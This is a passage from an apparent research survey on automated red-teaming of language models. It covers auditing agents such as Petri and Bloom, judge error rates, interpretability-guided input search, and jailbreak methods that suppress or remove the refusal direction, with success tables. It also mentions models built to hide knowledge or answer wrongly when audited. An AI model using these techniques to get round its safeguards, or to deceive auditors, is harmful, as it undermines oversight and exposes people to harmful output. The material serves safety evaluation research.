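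The paper uses the target text "over the lazy dog" to show that very different prompts can work. One tells the model to repeat the phrase, and another gives it the first half of the sentence about the quick brown fox. Nearly all the agents in *Claudini* missed the repetition shortcut. Repetition satisfies the criterion, but an auditor learns very little from a model repeating a phrase on request.

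Transluce has since used reinforcement learning to train investigators to write realistic prompts that elicit a described behaviour. Its summary, reprinted in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, lists open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families as targets. The result is a "propensity bound", a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's replies fit the description. It is a lower limit because a better investigator might find prompts that elicit the behaviour more often or more strongly.

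Newer investigators still tend to settle on similar ideas. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), investigators trained separately against the open model Gemma 4, with different random seeds and for different harmful topics, often arrived at the same kind of role-based framing. Over one training run, the prompts moved from openly hostile scenarios to academic ones. The similarity between investigators resembles the finding that PGD searches from different starting points end in similar places. It suggests that the target has a real and easily reached weakness, and that running ten investigators may not give ten times the coverage.

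### Auditing agents

Some failures appear only over several turns of conversation. Perez and colleagues had Gopher play a provocative user for up to eight turns and found that offensive replies became more common as the conversation continued. An auditing agent also holds multi-turn conversations with the model being tested, but has far more control over the situation.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is the best-known open tool of this kind. It uses three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. A person writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph describing a scenario and what to look for. The auditor then writes the target's system prompt (its standing instructions), plays the user, invents tools for the target and makes up their results.

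Suppose the kettle shop has a customer service assistant, and somebody wants to know whether it will claim to have issued a refund when it hasn't. An audit could go like this:

1. The auditor sets the target up as the shop's assistant, with a refund tool.
2. Playing the customer, it complains about a cracked kettle and asks for the money back.
3. When the target calls the refund tool, the auditor returns an error message.
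4. If the target admits that the refund failed, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try again with, say, a customer who is in a hurry.
5. The judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as user deception.

Rollback is useful because a refusal left in the conversation makes further refusals more likely. Early versions of the auditor hardly used it. They repeated the refused request or put more pressure on the target, and usually got another refusal. Rollback also makes failures harder to count. If an auditor tries five continuations and one goes wrong, that could be counted as a 20% failure rate or as one successful audit. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) turns rollback off so that each audit produces only one conversation.

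Petri needs a good deal of help from people. Anthropic found that current models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, and that a vague instruction to make the target attempt blackmail gave unconvincing results. The models were better at varying a scenario that a person had written. Users can also specify what to elicit and how to score it, as in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which has a separate seed and scoring guide for each failure. The seed tells the auditor what to elicit and to invent a fresh scenario for it. In the scoring guide for jailbreaks, a clear refusal scores 1, meaningful partial help 5 to 7, and concrete help 8 to 10.

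But Petri can find problems that weren't mentioned in the seed, provided that they appear in a situation someone thought to set up. The judge scores every transcript on 36 dimensions by default, including a deliberately broad one for any misaligned behaviour. An audit about refunds might therefore get a high score because the assistant insulted the customer, even if nobody had predicted that.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for measuring a behaviour that someone has already identified. The user supplies a description of the behaviour and, optionally, example transcripts. One agent interprets the description, another invents scenarios, a third acts them out with the target, and a judge scores the results. The main metric is the elicitation rate, usually the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Bloom has no rollback because it aims to measure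 how often the behaviour appears when conversations aren't rewound and retried.

| Method | What a person supplies | What the method invents |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues' question writers | Opening text, failure classifier | Questions |
| Curiosity-driven red teaming | The same, plus similarity measures and weights | Questions unlike earlier ones |
| Transluce's investigators | A reply or a description of a behaviour | Prompts |
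| Petri | A scenario and scoring dimensions | The conversation, including tools and their results |
| Bloom | A description of a behaviour | Scenarios and conversations |

An elicitation rate applies only to the scenarios that the tool invented. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions to test for political bias, GPT-5's questions were mostly neutral, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's. In a test of whether models favoured themselves, changing how much the evaluator reasoned also changed the rankings of most target models, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased.

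Conversation length can also matter. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare versions of GPT-4.1 trained on data filtered in different ways. With up to 30 turns, the version trained on data filtered by the paper's own method scored 0.09 points worse than the original model, and the version trained on unfiltered data scored 0.13 points worse. With 10 turns, the figures were 0.31 and 0.26, which reversed the order. These differences are tiny on a 10-point scale, but an experimenter who ran only one length might have taken the order seriously.

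### Making the conversation believable

Petri's auditor gave its targets many clues that they were being tested. Compared with messages people had sent to chatbots, the auditor's messages contained 5.8 times as many questions and used the word "curious" 233 times as often.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends it back for rewriting if it seems implausible. Its developers also revised the scenarios by hand. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of the test by a median of 47.3%. The developers had tuned the changes against stated awareness and had no firm evidence about unstated awareness. Some targets also took less unprompted initiative, probably because they missed opportunities that were subtler in the more realistic scenarios. A target can therefore get a lower score for bad behaviour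 because it didn't notice the temptation.

Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. An add-on called Dish runs audits with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software. In a related experiment on reward hacking, where a model games a test instead of doing the task, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The audits' win rate for realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly, so the less realistic audits don't seem to have given misleading results, at least for that behaviour.

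*ANCHOR* (2026) has its auditor work with command-line agents that carry out real actions in a live environment. Its targets never refused, while the same models refused 20% to 79% of the time under Petri. *ANCHOR* also trained its auditor specially for the job, so the difference can't be attributed to the real tools alone.

### Writing someone else's lines

A chat model works by continuing text. Special markers show where each speaker's turn begins, and normally the user writes one side of the conversation and the model writes the other. Someone searching for failures can ignore this arrangement if the interface allows it, even without access to the model's internals.

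In prefilling, the searcher writes the first words of the target model's reply and lets the model continue. GCG may run for hundreds of rounds to find a suffix that makes a reply open with agreement, but a searcher who can prefill types that opening directly. Prefilling therefore directly tests the assumption behind GCG that a model will carry on after opening with agreement. It is less informative about which failures an ordinary user could cause, since most users can't write the model's side of the conversation.

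Anthropic also used prefilling in Petri to test whether models' answers depended on their written reasoning. The auditor gave the target a logic puzzle and altered the target's reasoning to imply the opposite answer. It then rolled the conversation back, prefilled the altered reasoning, and let the target finish. Across 8,000 puzzles, models ignored the altered reasoning more often when the puzzle was easy, so their answers to easy puzzles apparently depended less on the written reasoning.

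Outsiders are losing access to prefilling. Many leading models no longer allow it, so it is off by default in the current version of Petri, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

In user-turn sampling, the searcher ends the text just after the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model writes what it expects a user to say. If its developer has trained it heavily on one kind of conversation, that kind may appear in the samples even though nobody thought to ask about it. The method requires access that lets the model continue raw text with no chat formatting. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of test models for comparing auditing methods, gives its auditing agent a tool for this.

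Perez and colleagues had already noticed the advantage of having a model generate its own test questions. Gopher generated both the questions and the answers, so they expected some of the questions to expose its faults. One question was about the email address of a specific organisation, which the chatbot had memorised. A person who didn't know what was in the training data would have had little reason to ask for it.

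### When the judge makes more mistakes than the target

All these methods produce far more text than anyone can read, so they rely on a classifier or judge model to find the failures. That works badly when failures are rare.

Suppose a target model fails in 0.1% of conversations, and the judge catches 90% of those failures but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. In 100,000 conversations, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 harmless conversations. Only about one in twelve of its 1,089 flags is a real failure.

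In general, if p is the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches and f its false-positive rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

With s = 90% and f = 1%, this gives:

| True failure rate | Rate the judge reports | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 8% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |
| 40% | 36.6% | 98% |

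The result in the top row is still useful for finding failures, because reading 1,089 transcripts and discarding the false alarms is much easier than reading 100,000. Perez and colleagues recommend using an inaccurate classifier this way, to suggest candidates that people or other classifiers then check.

The top row is useless for measuring a failure rate. The judge's flags give a rate eleven times too high, and would give a rate of 1% even for a model that never failed. In 10,000 conversations, such a model would get about 100 flags and this one about 109, but chance alone moves the count by about 10 either way.

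A second judge with the same error rates would cut the 999 false alarms to about 10 and keep 81 of the 90 real failures, if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. But the same odd transcript may well mislead two different judge models, and two runs of the same judge are even less independent.

A strong search makes failures more common among the inputs it tries, which moves the target down the table. But it can also raise f, because it selects inputs that the judge scores highly. A developer who measures a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary conversations can't assume the same rate for those inputs. The classifier that was 94% sure about the doctor reply may have been quite accurate on normal text.

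There is little published evidence that judges reach even a 1% false-positive rate. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and found a rank correlation of 0.86 with the scores of Claude Opus 4.1, the best judge they tried. This agreement is good, but they had refined the judge's instructions partly on Opus 4.1's mistakes. Forty transcripts are also too few to measure small error rates. Even if all 40 had been harmless and the judge had flagged none, the true false-positive rate could still be about 7%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 harmless transcripts with no false alarms.

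Anthropic advises users to compare Petri's scores between models and not to rely much on the absolute values. This works if the judge model makes the same mistakes about every model it scores, which isn't always true. In Petri's first tests, GPT-5 as a judge rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, but agreed more closely with those judges about other developers' models.

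Missed failures are harder to deal with because people normally read only the transcripts the judge flagged. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for flagging. In the example, if that raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%, someone would have to read another 999 harmless transcripts to find at most ten more failures.

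## How do interpretability-guided methods choose or score inputs?

Testers can find a failure only if they try an input that triggers it, however well they judge the results. Interpretability-guided methods use a model's internal states in two ways to choose which inputs to try.

One way is to look in the model's internal states for ideas about which inputs might make it fail, as the searcher did with the politeness pattern in the kettle shop's classifier. The searcher then tests each idea by giving the model ordinary text and checking its output.

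The other way is to use an internal state as the score. A program then searches for text that activates the politeness pattern as strongly as possible, much as GCG searches for text that raises the probability of a chosen reply. Misinterpreting the pattern misdirects the whole search, whereas it does little harm when the interpretation is only used to suggest a few tests.

### Five tools for reading activations

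A probe needs labelled examples. To build one for politeness, the shop would mark a few thousand reviews as polite or not, record the activation h at one layer for each review, and fit w and b so that

$$p(\text{polite} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

matches the marks. If the probe is also accurate on new reviews, the searcher can use it to pick out the politest complaints from last year and check how the classifier labelled them. But somebody has to think of politeness first.

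A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels in advance. In its standard form, it computes a list of feature strengths f from the activation h and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on active features:

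$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The list f is much longer than h, but the penalty makes most entries of f zero. Each activation therefore becomes a sum of a few columns of W_dec, one for each active feature. People usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, or they have a language model do this.

Thousands of features may be available, so the searcher needs a way to choose which to read. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act on the user's gender while denying any knowledge of it. They ranked features by average activation over part of the text, multiplied by log(1/d), where d is the fraction of all tokens on which the feature is active. This favors rarely active features. With natural logarithms, the multiplier is 0.7 for a feature active on half of all tokens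 and 9.2 for one active on one token in 10,000. In an example they picked for clarity, features related to women were strongly active while the model refused to state the user's gender.

The logit lens shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation by an "unembedding" matrix W_U to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same step to the activation h_ℓ at layer ℓ:

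$$p_\ell(t \mid x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)_t$$

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling of the final activation, and softmax is the conversion of scores into probabilities described earlier.

The same group had tested the logit lens on a word-guessing game in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). They trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without writing it. When the word was "smile", the logit lens gave it a high probability around layers 30 to 37. The peaks often came at ordinary tokens such as "the" or a comma. To list candidate words, the researchers averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the reply and removed the words the model had written. The models never confirmed a correct guess, so someone who didn't know the answer would have to check each candidate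 against the hints.

A steering vector changes an activation instead of just reading it. The usual recipe takes the average activation over one set of texts and subtracts the average over a contrasting set:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{polite}} - \bar{h}_{\text{blunt}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

If adding v to the classifier's activations while it reads a blunt complaint changes the label to "positive", polite complaints are worth testing. The tests are still necessary because customers can only submit text and can't edit the activations directly. The result also depends on α, since adding a large enough multiple of v will disrupt any model.

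An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave the oracle a prompt containing a question and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, they added an activation v_i from the target model at each placeholder, scaled to the size of the activation h_i that was already there:

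$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

They trained the oracles on about a million examples. The tasks included answering questions about a system prompt, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the ones whose activations the oracle received.

In one test, the target was a model trained to give risky financial advice. The researchers ran it and the original model on the same innocuous prompt and gave the oracle the difference between their activations. The oracle's answer pointed to risky finance, so an auditor would know to start asking the model about money.

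Oracles are easy to use, but their answers are hard to trust. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle's guesses were often wrong, and that they hadn't trained it to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also notes that an oracle may simply reconstruct the target's input from the activations and answer from that text, which the searcher could have read directly.

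To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people and gave them prompts containing only a person's name. When asked about that person's favourite food and similar facts, the oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. The oracles must therefore have recovered something that wasn't in the text. But the target models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly when asked directly, so direct questioning worked much better in this case, where the models had no reason to withhold the facts.

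### From a labelled feature to a test input

Suppose the shop has an SAE for its classifier and nobody suspects anything about politeness. The searcher can rank the features by how much they push the label towards "positive". For feature i, with strength f_i and decoder column d_i, the push is roughly

$$f_i \, (d_i \cdot g)$$

where g is the gradient of the difference between the "positive" and "negative" scores with respect to the activation. Most features near the top will make sense, such as "praise" or "recommends the product". One has the label "thanks and apologies", and it stands out because people also say thank you when they complain.

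With some invented numbers, the searcher can predict how polite a complaint has to be. The model gave the cracked-kettle review a 2% chance of being positive, which is a score difference of ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.9. Suppose each unit of the feature adds 0.4 to this difference, and each courteous phrase adds 3 units. The estimates are then:

| Courteous phrases added | Score difference | Predicted chance of "positive" |
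|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.9 | 2% |
| 1 | −2.7 | 6% |
| 3 | −0.3 | 43% |
| 4 | +0.9 | 71% |

The searcher writes complaints containing four courteous phrases and runs them through the classifier. Each complaint should have a control of the same length with neutral phrases instead, because any extra text might dilute the complaint. If the classifier labels the polite versions "positive" but not the controls, the searcher has found a class of failures. If the chance of an error stays at 2%, something is wrong with the label or the estimate. Suppressing the feature on the failing reviews then shows whether it caused the errors.

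Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used single neurons to choose inputs for a small model that judged whether one sentence followed from another. They found a neuron that was active when the second sentence contained "nobody" and that pushed the answer towards "contradiction". They then took a pair in which the first sentence described three women preparing a meal, and changed the second from "the ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The first sentence neither confirms nor rules out the new one, but the model answered "contradiction".

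This weakness could also be found without examining neurons. Mu and Andreas mention that earlier work had already listed "nobody" among the words most strongly associated with contradictions in the training data. Wallace and colleagues had also used gradients to find words that exploited the same kind of shortcut. But the neuron led Mu and Andreas to a readable sentence that they could write by hand.

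### Failures that internals suggested in image models

Researchers first tried this approach on image classifiers that are now obsolete. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter and colleagues at Google and OpenAI presented the activation atlas, a map of what a classifier has learned. They collected millions of activations from the network InceptionV1 and averaged similar ones within the cells of a grid. For each cell, they generated a picture of what the average activation represents and estimated which class it supports most.

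OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* describes an atlas that compares frying pans with woks. Much of what it showed was expected, since woks are rounder and deeper, but it also showed that the model counted noodles as evidence for a wok. This suggested a specific mistake that was easy to test, and adding noodles to the corner of a picture of a frying pan did fool the model.

Mu and Andreas produced descriptions of image neurons automatically. They marked where in each image a neuron was active and looked for a labelled concept C that covered the same area M, using the overlap score

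$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|M \cup C|}$$

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" describes neurons by combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One neuron that supported the label "swimming hole" matched the description "water that is not blue". Turning the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole changed the prediction to "grotto", and this worked on several other networks too. Another neuron supported "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor made the network classify it as a clean room, though other networks didn't make this mistake. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such descriptions lead to a working attack.

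In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This suggested that writing might override what was in the picture. When they stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod. Such attacks became known as typographic attacks.

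*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) worked in the opposite direction, starting with an attack and interpreting the results afterward. The attack used gradients to adjust the internal states of an image generator until it produced a patch that fooled the classifier. The patches contained recognisable shapes and textures, so a person could guess what the classifier was responding to. Testing that guess took a separate step, pasting in a natural image. In one such test, the pasted image made the classifier mistake a bee for a fly.

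### Using an internal state as the score

Feature visualisation generates an input that activates a chosen part of a model, such as a neuron or feature, as strongly as possible. For images, a program can start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the activation. People then look at the result to work out what that part of the model detects.

Text versions have to swap tokens instead. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted GCG for this purpose. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximises

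$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i} \log p(t_{i+1} \mid t_{\le i})$$

where f(t) is the activation that the prompt t produces and n is its length. The second term rewards text that a language model finds likely. The best balance differs between features, so EPO keeps several prompts at once, each with its own λ. This produces a range of prompts, from readable ones that activate the feature moderately to gibberish that activates it very strongly.

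One target was a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, that responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". EPO also revealed that the neuron responded to the typo "exmaple", and that stacking several of these phrases activated it more than any one of them. At a typical level of fluency, the best EPO prompts produced higher activations than the best examples from 500 million tokens of text. But the results were erratic, with the highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs on this neuron.

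*ADAPT* found similar variation when it used plain GCG to activate SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. For half of the difficult features, runs from the same starting prompt ended at least 0.2 apart, on a scale where 1 is the highest activation found in ordinary text. Some features respond to a single token, and a search gets little guidance until it finds that token by chance. *ADAPT*'s own method, which tries likely continuations before swapping tokens, beat GCG on 70% of 486 features.

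Rewarding fluency did not make GCG's prompts easier for human raters to interpret. The prompts that activated a feature most strongly were usually interpretable even when they weren't grammatical. Ungrammatical prompts are therefore less of a problem for labeling a feature than for finding out what a customer might type.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of search with asking GPT-4o to write prompts that activate each SAE feature. GPT-4o received a description of the feature and the texts known to activate it most. Even when only reasonably fluent prompts counted, EPO and two improved versions of it produced higher activations than GPT-4o's prompts for at least 97% of the features in each comparison. But a strongly activated feature isn't itself a failure, so the searcher still has to run the prompt and check whether the output meets the failure criterion.

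A probe can also supply the score. Graham and colleagues trained a model to give wrong answers to science questions whenever the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. When EPO used the probability of a wrong answer as its score, it found no prompts that resembled the trigger. When it used a probe for signs of an audit, its prompts led to wrong answers nearly every time. However, the researchers had fitted the probe to examples of the trigger, so it already contained most of the information the search needed. The result shows how much a good internal score can help, but a searcher first needs a way to get one.

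### How an interpretation can mislead the search

A neuron's label can be wrong. In the image network Mu and Andreas studied, the best single-concept label for one neuron was "bullring", but when they allowed longer descriptions, they found that it responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. A searcher who trusted the first label would have pasted bullrings into pictures and missed other sports fields, such as tennis courts. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand, and 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

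Graham and colleagues describe a language-model feature whose published label was misleading. GPT-4o used the label to write prompts, which barely activated the feature. The gradient search showed that the feature responded mostly to the number "1". Optimising an input can therefore correct a bad label, but it is also biased, because it only shows what produces extreme activations. For example, the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B also responded moderately to many unrelated prompts, and ordinary text is more likely to produce moderate activations than extreme ones.

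Probes can recover information from a model's activations even when the model doesn't use it. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of research between 2016 and 2019 in which probes recovered sentence length, grammatical categories and much else, and they caution researchers to think carefully about what such findings imply. The shop's classifier might represent the length of a review accurately and still give the same label at any length. A search that used a length probe as its score would then produce longer and longer reviews without changing any labels.

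The right concept may also be missing from the list of labels. Mu and Andreas found a neuron whose best description was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". It was apparently detecting vertical rails, but their dataset had no label for them. An SAE has a similar gap, because whatever it fails to rebuild remains in the error h − ĥ, which has no features and therefore no labels. If the classifier marks down reviews that mention a rival shop, and the SAE has no feature for this, reading the whole list of features won't reveal the problem.

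Finally, the result depends on which inputs the model is processing when the searcher reads its activations. The logit lens revealed the word "smile" because the model was using it to give hints, and might not have revealed it while the model was discussing the weather. The result also depends on which token positions the searcher reads. Karvonen and colleagues fed activations from the whole prompt to their oracle for simplicity, but found that using a single token worked better in the word-guessing game.

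This is a serious limitation when the searcher is looking for a planted trigger, such as the warehouse name in the shop's tampered classifier. The feature for that warehouse may stay at zero on every review that doesn't name it, in which case reading activations on those reviews would not reveal the trigger. A searcher who already had a complaint that named the warehouse could see the wrong label without looking inside the model.

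## Does an internal signal improve the same search?

A chatbot's refusals are easier to study through its activations than a planted trigger is, because almost any harmful request will produce a refusal. Researchers can record a model's activations on hundreds of such requests, find the internal state that goes with refusing, and use it to score jailbreak attempts. Several groups have used this score in an existing search and changed little else, so their results are fairly direct evidence on whether interpretability improves a search.

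### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, all of them now superseded. For each model, they computed a steering vector by contrasting 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones. They did this at every layer and at each token position after the instruction, then kept the vector r that controlled refusal best on other instructions. To remove it from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along r̂ (r scaled to length 1):

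$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot x)$$

Doing this at every layer and position largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding r at one layer instead made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Adversarial inputs also seem to act on the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues took a suffix that jailbroke a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model and added it to 128 harmful requests. The suffix reduced the refusal direction in the last token's activations to about the level seen on harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. This was only one suffix on one small model, but it suggests that a search could deliberately look for inputs that suppress the refusal direction.

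Later work has found that refusal involves more than one direction. In *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025), removing several directions worked better than removing one on all eight models tested. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes the single direction as one dominant axis of a larger subspace. According to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), training a model on more varied refusal openings can weaken the attack that removes one direction. A search might therefore push a model's activation along the single refusal direction to zero and still get a refusal.

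### The same evolutionary search with a probe

AutoDAN, a jailbreak method from 2023, starts with a handwritten template that contains the harmful request. It produces a population of variants, for example by swapping words for synonyms, and scores each variant p by

$$F(p) = \log P_M(t \mid p)$$

where t is an agreeable opening to the reply, much like GCG's target. The best variants become the parents of the next round. AutoDAN needs token probabilities but no gradients.

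Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, changed the score and called the result Mechanistic AutoDAN. Their score is

$$F^{(\ell)}(p) = -P(\text{refusal} \mid h_\ell(p))$$

where a probe estimates the probability of refusal from the activation at layer ℓ and the last token of the prompt. The program can stop the forward pass at that layer. On the 64-layer Qwen-3.6-27B, a probe at block 10 saves 54 layers of computation per candidate.

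Both versions then run the top candidates through the whole model, and GPT-5-mini judges the full replies. The search ends at the first reply that it counts as harmful. (A person who read 100 of the replies without seeing the verdicts agreed with 98 of them.)

| Target model | Template alone | AutoDAN | Probe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 0% | 89%, 17.4 s per iteration | 82%, 4.8 s (block 10, linear) |
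| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 4% | 87%, 0.80 s | 96%, 0.32 s (block 1, small network) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34% | 100%, 0.69 s | 100%, 0.36 s (block 2, small network) |

Each figure comes from 100 requests, so the seven-point gap on the 27B model could be due to chance. The two small-model rows show results for the best of eight probes. With the other seven, the search succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests to the 4B model and 92% to 99% of requests to the 3B model.

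### Selecting for more refusal

These results seem to show that an internal score that takes little compute can replace the output score, if the probe was guiding the search. Collu and colleagues also ran the search backwards on the two small models, keeping the candidates that the probe rated *most* likely to be refused. This should have ruined the search if the probe was guiding it.

Whether the search selected for or against refusal made almost no difference. In either direction, it succeeded on an average of 95% of requests across the six Llama probes tested both ways, and 90% across the four probes on the 4B Qwen model. With one of the Llama probes, selecting for refusal raised success from 92% to 99%.

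So the probe wasn't responsible for the success on these models. Collu and colleagues credit the synonym swaps and the evolutionary procedure, and repeated attempts alone can produce a high success rate. Suppose each reworded template has a 4% chance of working and the program fully tests one per round. After 80 rounds, the limit for the small models, the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.96⁸⁰, or 96%. AutoDAN's own score may also have made no difference, but Collu and colleagues reversed only the probe's score, so they didn't test this.

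The probe's training data may be part of the reason. They trained it on about 7,000 prompts, roughly half of them requests that a model should refuse and the rest harmless. In a search, though, every candidate contains the same harmful request. A probe can distinguish a request for malware from a request for a recipe almost perfectly and still be poor at predicting which of two prompts containing the same request the model will refuse.

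They ran no reversed search on the 27B model, which is where they think the probe helped. Their evidence is that the choice of layer mattered a lot there:

| Linear probe on Qwen-3.6-27B | Accuracy on held-out prompts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 88% | 32% |
| Block 10 | 97% | 82% |
| Block 32 | 99.5% | 73% |

Selection affects the outcome on this model, since the rest of the search was the same each time. But the block 1 probe may have done worse than random choice, by favouring prompts that the model refused. The block 10 probe adds little if random choice would succeed on 70% of requests and a great deal if it would succeed on 30%, but nobody has published the success rate for random choice.

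### Subspace Rerouting

*Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) makes a similar change to GCG. Its method, Subspace Rerouting, keeps GCG's gradient-ranked token swaps but replaces the target text with a search for a suffix that moves the activations at several layers into the region they normally occupy on harmless requests. One version defines that region with probes and another with refusal directions. A third looks for a suffix that reduces the output of the attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that seem to handle safety.

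| Target model | Probes | Refusal directions | GCG | No suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91% | 95% | 85% | 12% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88% | 53% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 84% | 54% | 53% | 0% |

Winninger and colleagues claim 80% to 95% success "within minutes or even seconds", but that range counts only the better version of the attack for each model. The attention version did much worse on Llama and Gemma. It reached 94% on Qwen, but the same attack on randomly chosen late attention heads did too, and the paper tells readers to discard that result. The same caution applies here as with the reversed probe, because Qwen was so easy to jailbreak that a meaningless score also worked.

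The large gap on Llama is probably due in part to a weak GCG baseline. That baseline produced harmful replies to 6% of prompts, while Tan and colleagues' own GCG runs on Llama-3.2-1B produced them for 39.9%. Their prompts and judge were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the fifteenfold improvement probably wouldn't hold against a well-run GCG.

Winninger and colleagues also varied how many layers the score covered, using a three-token suffix on Llama-3.2-1B. When they targeted only layer 5, the search moved the activation there as intended, but activations in later layers returned to the refusal region and every attempt failed. A searcher who reads only one layer can therefore easily mistake a temporary change for a jailbreak. Targeting layers 5 and 14 succeeded 54% of the time, and adding layer 10 raised this to 100%.

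The refusal directions did much worse than the probes, which is odd because the probes' weights pointed in almost the same direction. Both scores should have measured nearly the same thing. Winninger and colleagues suspect that they chose a poor formula for the refusal-direction loss. If so, the search may need a good loss formula as well as the right internal concept.

### Adding refusal to GCG's own score

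A searcher doesn't have to give up the output score to use an internal one. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, combined them:

$$L(x) = -(1-\beta)\log p(y \mid q, x) + \beta \sum_{h} (\hat{r} \cdot h)^2$$

Here q is the harmful request, x is the suffix, and y is the target reply. The sum runs over activations at the last input token in every layer, and β weights the refusal term.

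On 50 requests to Llama-3, GCG succeeded on 2% and the combined method on 58%. Huang and colleagues also replaced the stock target reply with what the model writes when they remove its refusal direction. With the stock reply and equal weights on the two terms, the method still reached 50%, so most of the gain came from the refusal term. The best weight they tried was β = 0.75, which worked better than either term alone.

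Part of the gap again reflects a weak baseline. When each of the 50 suffixes GCG had found for single requests was tried on all 50 requests, the best one worked on 18%. Picking the best of GCG's own suffixes therefore closed some of the gap without examining the model's internals.

The gain might also come simply from penalising refusal, rather than from measuring it internally. *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) adds refusal suppression to a GCG-type search by making refusal wording less likely in the output. Such an attack would be the natural control, but the main comparisons in Huang and colleagues' paper don't include one.

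Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, dropped the output target completely. They gave each score 200 steps of the same GCG search on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an old model, and tested one suffix per score on new requests:

| Score | Replies without a stock refusal | Harmful replies, by two judges |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0%, 0% |
| GCG's output target | 76% | 0%, 0% |
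| Refusal direction at one layer and position | 84% | 6%, 4% |
| Refusal direction at all layers and positions | 91% | 9%, 1% |
| Refusal direction removed from the activations | 98% | 54%, 62% |

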